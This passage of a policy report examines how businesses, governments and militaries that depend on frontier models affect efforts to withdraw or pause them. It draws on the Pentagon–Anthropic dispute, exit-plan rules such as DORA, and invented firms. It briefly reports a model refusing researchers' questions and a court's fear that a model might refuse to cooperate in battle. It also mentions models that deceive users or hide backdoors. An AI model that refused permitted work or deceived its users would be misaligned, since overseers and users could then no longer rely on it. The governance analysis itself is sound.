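Of the objectors to the slowdown cited here, only Perplexity builds on other companies' models, and its complaint was about competition. This is weak evidence that downstream businesses didn't mind, because NPR was asking AI companies, and a firm like Redmarsh may have had an opinion that no reporter asked for.

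### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) in federal court in California. They allege that the companies' public exchange on September 12 was part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to a company slowing its own work for safety, only to competitors agreeing to do so.

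A class action avoids the problem Olson described. If slower progress made a subscription worth $2 a month less, a subscriber would lose $24 a year and wouldn't complain to anyone. But ten million subscribers would lose $240 million, and a lawyer who hopes for a share of that has a good reason to organize them. Redmarsh couldn't join a similar case against Anthropic, because Anthropic's business contract rules out class actions.

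SpaceXAI invoked arbitration and tried to separate itself from the case, but the judge refused, as Mathur-Ashton reported on November 16 in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, while Altman thought companies could begin without one. If the subscribers won, an industry-wide pause would probably need a law or a waiver first, and its opponents could lobby against either.

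### A halt on training and a halt on use

The subscribers complain that their products will improve more slowly. They don't claim they will lose the products, because a halt on training leaves existing models running. A halt on use would shut those models down, and Redmarsh would lose $4.4 million.

The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI were all about development. The employees wanted a way to pace it, and Amodei wanted companies and governments to coordinate on it. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, went furthest, proposing a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments could be sure that leading AI wouldn't escape human control. Even under her plan, Redmarsh could have kept reviewing leases with its existing model. Of the restrictions discussed here, only the limits on Chinese models would have stopped firms from using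 models they already relied on, and even a complete ban on Chinese models would have left them the American ones.

A halt on training could still be expensive for Redmarsh. In the earlier example, a model two releases away would let its agent negotiate routine clauses, doubling the firm's margin to $200,000 a week. With a year's delay, Redmarsh would forgo $5.2 million, more than it would lose from a year without frontier models. But the firm can't count on that money, because the new model might not negotiate well, and competitors would get it on the same day and cut their prices. During the halt, Redmarsh would save the $60,000 a year it spends on moving between models, if its provider had no successor to make room for and kept selling the current model.

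Redmarsh would also have little harm to show a legislator, since it would have no unreviewed leases and no need to lay off staff. A halt on training, even one that covers every provider, should therefore meet much less resistance from downstream businesses than a halt on use.

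## Governments and militaries as dependent customers

If Redmarsh loses its model, it can complain or switch to another. A government that relies on the same model may also be able to decide whether the provider withdraws it. It can order a withdrawal, as the American government did with Fable 5. It could also forbid one, or compel the provider to keep supplying the model.

The fullest evidence comes from the US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The government was trying to leave a provider, not to prevent a model's withdrawal, so the case mainly shows how quickly a rich and powerful customer can switch. It also shows what such a customer threatens to do when a provider won't supply on its terms.

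### How the Pentagon came to use Claude

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the early history, most of which both sides accept. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

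That comes to at most $100 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. The department's leverage came from its legal powers and its hold over contractors. Some of them had built Claude into products they sold to the government, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence and other data.

The usage policy for military work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

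Anthropic also could not take the model back. Once it has delivered a model to the department's systems, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that copy, according to evidence that the government didn't rebut. A closed model supplied to a military can therefore be as hard to recall as an open-weight one. Redmarsh's provider, by contrast, can stop answering its requests at any moment. If Anthropic found that Claude Gov deceived its users, it could warn the Pentagon and refuse to supply another version, but officials would decide whether to turn off the copy they had.

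### The ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

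Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and keep it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second implied it was essential to national security.

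Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

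Hegseth declared that Anthropic would continue to supply the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. The Pentagon therefore chose its own notice period and expected Anthropic to honor it, while Redmarsh gets the 30 days in its provider's contract.

Negotiations continued after the department labeled Anthropic a risk. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that he thought "we are very close here." In April, while the department was still calling the company a risk, one of its agencies, the National Security Agency, began using Anthropic's newest product, the Mythos model, to look for software flaws or for related work, according to news reports that Lin cites.

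### How long the exit took

| Customer | Step | Days after Trump's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude | 0 |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Took Anthropic's models off its shared AI platform | 0 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access | 4 |
| Treasury | Removed Anthropic's models | About 7 |
| Defense Department, classified work | About 90 percent moved, by its own account | 195 |
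| Defense Department, all use | Said that use had ended | 220 |

The civilian agencies had bought Claude in a way that made it easy to drop. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA, which buys for the rest of the government, agreed to offer Claude to all three branches for a token $1. OpenAI and Google made similar offers that month, and GSA's platform let employees choose among several companies' models. Farrell and Klemperer describe how low introductory prices often tie a buyer to one seller, but having three cheap offers at once made it easier for agencies to leave any of them.

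Some civilian work stopped. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause projects that used Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its Claude service, and on March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department had decided to leave before it knew what leaving would involve. One company with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

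The Pentagon took much longer. Hegseth's six months ended on August 27. An internal memo of March 5 allowed 180 days, which ended on September 1, and officials later worked toward September 30. On October 5 the department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Claude was still helping with research, intelligence and operations against Iran a week earlier, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in a BBC report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline.

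Dependence was probably not the only reason for the delay, though Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, mostly blames it. She told the BBC that the slow exit showed that such models "are not just plug and play". But the war with Iran began the day after Hegseth set his deadline, which made it a bad time for commanders to change the software that sorts intelligence. In March Lin suspended the government's ban, although she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. Some officials also seem to have hoped for a deal.

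Dependence probably explains why the exit took months instead of days. The department tests each new model for security and performance before approving it for operations, and it had to do this for several suppliers. The cause of the last five weeks is less clear. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael, the official who ran the transition, told reporters on September 10 that all the work on Maven, the most important system, had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, by contrast, described Claude as embedded in Maven, without saying when it was removed. Both accounts could be right if the last uses were elsewhere.

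Even the word "ceased" may be too strong. On November 20 a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it wasn't using it for war or supply chain activities, or for "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out using Claude for office work.

### What users thought of the replacements

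By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It signed contracts with all three companies, and some military departments adopted OpenAI's tools.

Michael said that people who used Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had led the fight against Anthropic, so he had a motive to say this. The users may also have been comparing new models with an old one, since a copy of Claude Gov doesn't improve after delivery. Still, an intelligence analyst could well prefer a newer model, and a fair test might have shown the same preference.

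A former senior official gave the BBC a different account, saying that at the time of the order there was "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI". People had that concern before they had tried the replacements.

Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the government's setup. On GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform for unclassified work, employees couldn't build agents, connect other software or give the model access to their inboxes. Claude might have been almost as slow under the same restrictions, so the time difference isn't strong evidence that it was hard to replace. Government users who have only a chat window can change models easily, because they haven't been able to build anything on top of one.

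The evidence as a whole suggests that the replacements were good enough for the Pentagon to work with. Nobody has published a comparison of the intelligence reports analysts produced before and after the change, and the Pentagon would be unlikely to release one.

### Contractors caught in between

Contractors had less time to think than the Pentagon did. Hegseth's post put their military contracts at risk if they kept buying from Anthropic for any purpose. Before Lin suspended the ban on March 26, many had begun looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company, worried about what its label might mean for them.

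Several associations of government contractors protested in a brief to Lin's court, describing "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and saying that some members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Industry Trade Associations (2026) also filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the appeals court in Washington. This is one of the clearest cases of downstream businesses organizing to defend their access to a provider. As Olson would expect, existing associations did the organizing while individual customers looked for substitutes.

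But the associations also feared that the government could do the same to any of their members without making findings or giving them a hearing. A contractor could support a ban on a dangerous model and still sign that brief, because the complaint was about the lack of process.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two similarly named laws for the same threat. The first lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier because an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the order, though it could still choose any AI supplier.

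The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Anthropic had to challenge its designation under this law at the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

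On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate in battle, whether or not its developer meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

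Judge Lin read the same history differently. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. She also noted that Amodei had told the department he didn't object to the operation. The courts disagreed about the motive too: the majority in Washington thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin thought it had acted because the company publicized its refusal.

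Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

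### When the provider is foreign

The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic because both are American, but a British ministry that lost access to a model on an American order would have no such leverage. Allied governments were in this position during the June suspension, which they had done nothing to cause.

Britain's agreements with AI companies wouldn't have guaranteed its access to their models. The government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, covering the use of their models in public services. These are statements of intent with no legal force, so they don't oblige either company to keep supplying them. An ordinary contract like Redmarsh's would offer little more protection. British officials can ask Washington for an exemption, but only as a diplomatic favor.

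Europe's worry about depending on foreign technology suppliers is older than foundation models. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had not stopped serving the court. The court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. France's armed forces ministry has since signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral to run its models on French infrastructure.

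A government can protect itself from foreign orders by running a model on its own machines. France gives up some quality for this independence, because Mistral's models have been weaker than the best American ones. As with Claude Gov, only the customer could remove a faulty copy. The European Commission might not be able to help, because the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. If governments worry more about a sudden cutoff, there will be more copies that providers can't switch off.

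### Would a government protect a dangerous model?

The Pentagon's case can be read as evidence that state customers protect models from withdrawal. Officials kept using Claude during a war even though their secretary had banned it. The appeals court was reluctant to interfere with military supply, and a judge who defers to a general's decision to drop a model would probably also defer to a decision to keep one.

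The September ruling could also make providers more cautious about withdrawing models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* interprets the law as covering a supplier's potential to "deny, disrupt, or limit" functions that the government considers necessary. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a company able to withhold important technology is a risk even if it means no harm. A provider that reserves the right to pull an unsafe model has that ability. If the ruling stands, a provider that wants military contracts has a reason to promise not to use it. The court was considering limits on use, and nobody has yet applied its reasoning to a safety withdrawal, so this is a guess about what lawyers will advise.

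On the opposite reading, governments are the customers best able to switch. The Pentagon replaced a model that it had used in classified work, during a war, in a little over seven months. A firm like Redmarsh would have run out of money long before then, but a government can keep paying the old supplier while it tests new ones, and can order its contractors to do the same. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". A department with three approved suppliers has less reason to oppose the withdrawal of any one supplier's model.

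In the first week after a provider discovers a fault in its model, the Pentagon would probably keep using that model because it would have no other. After a year, it could have switched to a rival's model, but like Redmarsh, it would be stuck if the rivals' models had the same fault.

A government could also let chosen customers keep the model without saving it for everyone, as the administration did with Mythos 5 in June. The military's own copies would survive a public withdrawal anyway. Officials would find it easier to order the public version shut down if their analysts could keep using the private one, so Redmarsh shouldn't count on the Pentagon as an ally.

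Whether a military would resist withdrawing a model also depends on the kind of danger it poses. An army may want a model more because it can help people attack computers, as long as outsiders can't use it. But a model that deceives its users would endanger an army that used it. In the memo that justified the ban, Michael warned of a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin found no evidence that this was true of Claude, but an official who believed it of any model would have good reason to remove every copy.

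## Exit plans and fallback providers

The Pentagon had relied on one model and took more than seven months to replace it. In the earlier calculations, testing rivals' models in advance cut the cost to Redmarsh of losing its provider from $800,000 to $142,000, which weakened its reason to lobby. But firms are tempted to put off preparing because it costs money every year and a withdrawal may never come. Some laws, mostly in finance, now require them to prepare.

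### What the law already requires

The most detailed duties are in the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers the digital services they buy from outside suppliers, almost certainly including model APIs. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for these services. Before signing a new one, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier, or on closely connected ones, for other important work.

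If a service supports a "critical or important" function, the firm also needs an exit plan. It must identify alternatives, write the plan down, test it and review it periodically, so that the firm can leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

The bank decides which functions are important. If a model only summarizes documents that staff also read, the bank could reasonably conclude that it needs no exit plan. Once staff stop reading the documents, the function may have become important, and if it has, the bank must inform its supervisor. Redmarsh became dependent in this way, though DORA doesn't bind it. But a bank that bought lease reviews from Redmarsh for an important function would have to weigh the risk from Redmarsh's dependence on a model provider.

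DORA also lets EU regulators oversee suppliers that many financial firms rely on. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a meeting in Paris on December 2, 2026, Mark Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that specialist AI companies would probably meet the criteria in the future, according to UA.News' *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*. Patricia Dunne of the Central Bank of Ireland called it only a matter of time. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) links possible supervision of AI companies to the industry's growing dependence on outside technology.

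These overseers can inspect a supplier and recommend changes, including to contract terms that could create a single point of failure. If a supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, they can fine it daily, by up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover, for at most six months. For a supplier with $36.5 billion in yearly turnover, that is up to $1 million a day, or about $180 million in total. They can't impose this fine on a supplier for ignoring a recommendation.

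Bringing model providers under this regime could make it harder to withdraw a model for safety reasons. Financial supervisors want banks' services to keep running, so if the European Commission asked a provider to withdraw a model, the provider could cite the supervisors' worries about stability as a reason to delay. Supervisors would worry less if banks had working exit plans.

Other rules bind different companies, and some of them don't clearly cover model APIs:

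| Rules | Whom they bind | Main duty | Do they reach model APIs? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | EU financial firms, and suppliers designated as critical | Registers, tested exit plans, transition periods | Yes, through the firms that buy them; no specialist AI developer is designated yet |
| UK outsourcing rules | UK banks and insurers | Exit plans for material outsourcing | Yes, if the use is material |
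| UK critical third parties regime | Four cloud companies | Resilience tests, self-assessments, incident reports | Only through cloud services |
| EU Data Act | Sellers of cloud-type services to EU customers | Help customers switch | Probably, for metered APIs |
| Indian outsourcing rules | Banks and other regulated lenders | Contingency plans, board reviews | Yes, in one law firm's view |

Britain designated its first four critical third parties in July 2026. The Treasury designates companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*. IBTimes UK's *Banking Outages Put Big Tech in the Spotlight* (2026) lists the four as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and reports that the Treasury found more than 65 percent of British organizations rely on them. Regulators supervise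 only the systemic services these companies sell to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

The EU Data Act also gives rights to customers outside finance. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a cloud customer can extend the 30-day period for leaving a provider once, for as long as it thinks appropriate. The provider must keep the service running during that time, though it could probably do so with a different model. The provider doesn't have to hand over trade secrets, so Redmarsh couldn't demand the weights of its fine-tuned variant.

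In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, the lawyer Ian Gauci argues that the Act covers a model API that companies pay for by the token. He compares a consumer chatbot with music streaming, which the Commission's guidance excludes because the customer buys music and not computing power. An API customer, in his view, is in substance buying computing power. The guidance isn't binding, and NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026) describes the limits of the Act's coverage as unsettled for some AI services. The same article reports that public bodies in the Nordic countries increasingly ask bidders for a credible exit route, even in Norway, where the Act doesn't yet apply.

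From January 12, 2027, providers that the Act covers can't charge customers for switching. But customers still pay engineers to test and reconnect their software, and may pay two providers during the move, as Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January* points out. The ban wouldn't have saved Redmarsh anything, because none of its $180,000 cost of moving to a rival was a fee to its old provider. In TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*, OVHcloud, a French company that competes with the American cloud providers, similarly complains that the law leaves in place proprietary data formats and "teams trained on a single environment".

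India's central bank expects banks to assess exit, country and concentration risk in all outsourcing. After the suspension of Fable 5, Viswanathan and Wadehra, partners at an Indian law firm, argued in *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI* that using a model API for work such as credit decisions counts as outsourcing, so a bank must consider other suppliers or bringing the work back in-house. They think the in-house option is impractical, because banks lack the hardware and the provider owns the model.

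The United States has moved in the other direction. In 2026, federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general asked Congress to do the opposite (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

### Whether existing plans would work

There is little public evidence on how good exit plans are. British regulators intend to spend the first year of their new regime studying the risks, and the EU's overseers mainly examine the suppliers. Neither directly tests whether a bank could leave its supplier.

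Two outages offer some indirect evidence of how quickly companies can switch providers. According to UA.News, a Google Cloud failure in October 2026 disrupted a number of European financial companies for several hours, and a Microsoft failure in November lasted 24 hours. The companies that Google's failure disrupted evidently couldn't move their work elsewhere at once. Having an exit plan won't keep a service running on the first day, because the plan is for leaving a supplier permanently and may take weeks. The disruption therefore doesn't prove that their exit plans were bad.

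### A plan for one bank

Larkfield, an invented Irish bank, uses a model to read the payslips, bank statements and property valuations that come with mortgage applications. It receives 200 applications a day. With the model's summary, a loan officer finishes one in half an hour, so the officers work 100 hours a day in total. Without the summary, each application takes two hours. Larkfield's plan has six steps:

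1. List every use of a model, including those inside software the bank buys. When Fable 5 went offline, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, aliases and routing rules, because some programs automatically adopt a provider's latest model. They might therefore call a suspended model that nobody had deliberately chosen.
2. Rank the uses by the harm if they stopped. Larkfield could live without its email-drafting tool for months. But if the mortgage assistant stopped, officers could finish only 50 applications a day. At $200 for each application they couldn't finish, as customers went to other lenders, the bank would lose $30,000 a day.
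3. Choose fallbacks. The present model misreads an important figure in 1 application in 100, and a rival's model does so in 3. With the rival's model, officers would spend an extra 15 minutes on each application. An open-weight model on the bank's own machines makes the mistake in 8 and would need an extra half hour. Larkfield picks the rival's model first and keeps the open-weight one in reserve.
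4. Store prompts, test documents and past results on the bank's own computers, which makes the technical migration easier.
5. Negotiate notice and transition terms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Ends Partnership With Cursor After SpaceX Acquisition* reports that OpenAI generally uses customized contracts for large partners, so a bank may get better terms than Redmarsh. Viswanathan and Wadehra expect such contracts to make an exception for government orders. For a safety withdrawal, Larkfield should ask for continued service from another model, since a promise to keep supplying the faulty one would defeat the purpose.
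6. Rehearse. Twice a year Larkfield runs a day's applications through each fallback and has some officers work entirely by hand. The first switch to the rival takes three days because the security approval has expired. The next one takes a day.

If the provider withdrew the model without notice and Larkfield had no plan, finding, approving and testing a new supplier would take 30 working days and cost $250,000.

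| Situation | Days until full volume | Loss over 30 working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No plan | 30 | $1,150,000 |
| Rival's model takes over | 1 | $162,500 |
| Rival's model is also unavailable; open-weight model takes over | 3 | $475,000 |

With the rival's model as its fallback, Larkfield has one bad day, pays for 29 days of extra checking at $50 an hour, and spends $60,000 to prepare a new fallback. With the open-weight model, it has three bad days and more checking, and it still has to pay $250,000 to find a new supplier.

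If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival's model is unavailable too, the plan reduces Larkfield's average loss from $1,150,000 to $225,000. A $40,000 effort to save the model would then need about an 18 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 3.5 percent without the plan, so preparation does weaken the bank's reason to object.

But the plan costs $200,000 a year and, at the 4 percent yearly chance of a sudden suspension used earlier, saves an average of only $37,000 a year. It would pay for itself only if Larkfield expected a sudden withdrawal about once every four or five years. Some of the money buys testing that the bank would need anyway when its provider retires a model, but probably not enough to close the gap. Without a requirement, Larkfield would prepare less. The plan also benefits the public by making a dangerous model easier to remove, but Larkfield gets nothing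 for that. This is a good argument for legally requiring exit plans, at least for firms whose failure would be used as a reason to keep a faulty model on sale.

### When the fallback fails too

The one-in-five chance is invented, but fallbacks can fail in familiar ways. The two models may run in the same company's data centers, so one outage could stop both. Larkfield could buy Claude and an OpenAI model through a single cloud account and look diversified while still depending on one cloud provider. The bank should discover this when it answers DORA's question about closely connected suppliers, if it traces where each model runs.

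A legal order could also cover both a company's main provider and its fallback. The United States restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and in the same month asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. An Irish bank with two American suppliers could lose access to the newest models from both because of decisions in Washington. A European model would avoid this problem, but it might be weaker.

The rival's model may have the same fault as the one it replaces. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models above a certain size, or of a certain design, might share some dangerous capabilities across the industry. Testing the fallback on mortgage documents wouldn't reveal such a fault, so Larkfield would have to rely on the developer or a government institute to check for it.

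A fallback provider can run out of capacity even if the fallback itself works perfectly. Suppose the rival has enough spare computers for 20 banks like Larkfield but has sold standby contracts to 60. If the main provider withdrew its model and 30 of those banks switched to the rival on the same day, ten would get nothing. No single bank can see this risk, because each knows only its own contract. Supervisors could add up the contracts in DORA's registers, provided the registers identify the standby ones. A bank that could afford it could avoid this risk by reserving computers outright, but they would be idle most of the time.

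An industry-wide pause on serving frontier models would stop the rival's model along with the main one. If the pause lasted a year, or 250 working days, and Larkfield needed 60 of them to hire people to read documents by hand, it would lose $4.65 million. If its open-weight model was weak enough to remain legal, the loss would be about $1.3 million. If the pause covered that model too, but Larkfield could immediately recall 40 trained people from other jobs, their time would cost $3.75 million. Preparation therefore also gives the bank less reason to oppose a pause, but it helps much less than it does when one provider is lost, unless an older model can read most of the documents.

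### What providers can do in advance

Providers bear much of the responsibility for preparation because they decide when to withdraw a model and how much warning customers get. *Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, recommends that developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict or remove a model, and that they require customers to keep fallbacks, especially for critical infrastructure and other high-stakes uses. The fallback could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff, depending on the customer. In the paper's scenario of a model that attackers have learned to manipulate, the developer moves customers with safety-critical uses to less capable systems or human operators before removing the model for everyone.

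They also suggest sorting customers into groups before anything goes wrong. A developer would phone a hospital's software supplier before emailing ordinary subscribers. It could promise refunds or credits on different terms for each group. But it should exclude emergency withdrawals from its promises about service availability, or it may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model to keep those promises.

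Another obstacle is that a developer that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies could form a club, like those in which shipowners insure one another against large losses, to cover part of the cost of pulling a model. The club would need rules to stop companies from joining only when they expected to make a claim. It might reduce opposition to withdrawal more than customers' fallbacks would, because the provider has the most to lose and can persuade its customers to oppose withdrawal too. The club wouldn't compensate Redmarsh directly.

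O'Brien and colleagues concede that contracts can't guarantee a working backup, because a customer may agree to keep one and then build it poorly. A provider that discovered this on the day of a withdrawal would have to choose between harming the customer and leaving the model on. The paper leaves open whether regulators can already require fallbacks in high-risk industries. DORA comes close for finance by requiring banks to be able to leave a supplier, but that isn't quite the same as being able to keep operating when the supplier withdraws a model overnight.

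*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) builds on the proposal by making deployment corrections one layer of a broader defense. It stresses that developers need thresholds for using them, along with continuous logging and monitoring. Publishing those thresholds would also help customers. Larkfield, for example, could write into its own plan which findings would trigger a switch.

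### Whether good fallbacks deepen dependence

A critic could object that this preparation makes society more dependent on AI. If Larkfield has two backups and has rehearsed switching to them successfully, its managers may decide that the bank no longer needs officers who can read a mortgage application unaided. They might never have taken that risk with a single supplier. The bank would then find it much harder to stop using models altogether, even though it could give up any one of them more easily.

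O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence on models to grow as more people use them for more sensitive work. They note that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the use of AI than to rely on a fallback.

Firms may lose those skills with or without a fallback. Redmarsh stopped hiring paralegals while it had only one provider, because the one-hour review made money. Competition would push Larkfield the same way, and a bank with neither a fallback nor trained staff is in the worst position. The objection is therefore a reason to care what fallbacks consist of, but not a reason to do without them. If the backup is another frontier model, it makes removing a single model easier but wouldn't make a pause any easier.

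DORA requires banks to have alternatives, but a second frontier provider can currently satisfy that requirement. Supervisors could ask that at least one alternative for an important function work without any frontier model, and that the bank rehearse it with real applications. Larkfield already does this with its open-weight model and its days of reading by hand. If a bank found the rehearsal impossible, both it and its supervisor would learn that it could no longer do the work without a frontier model.
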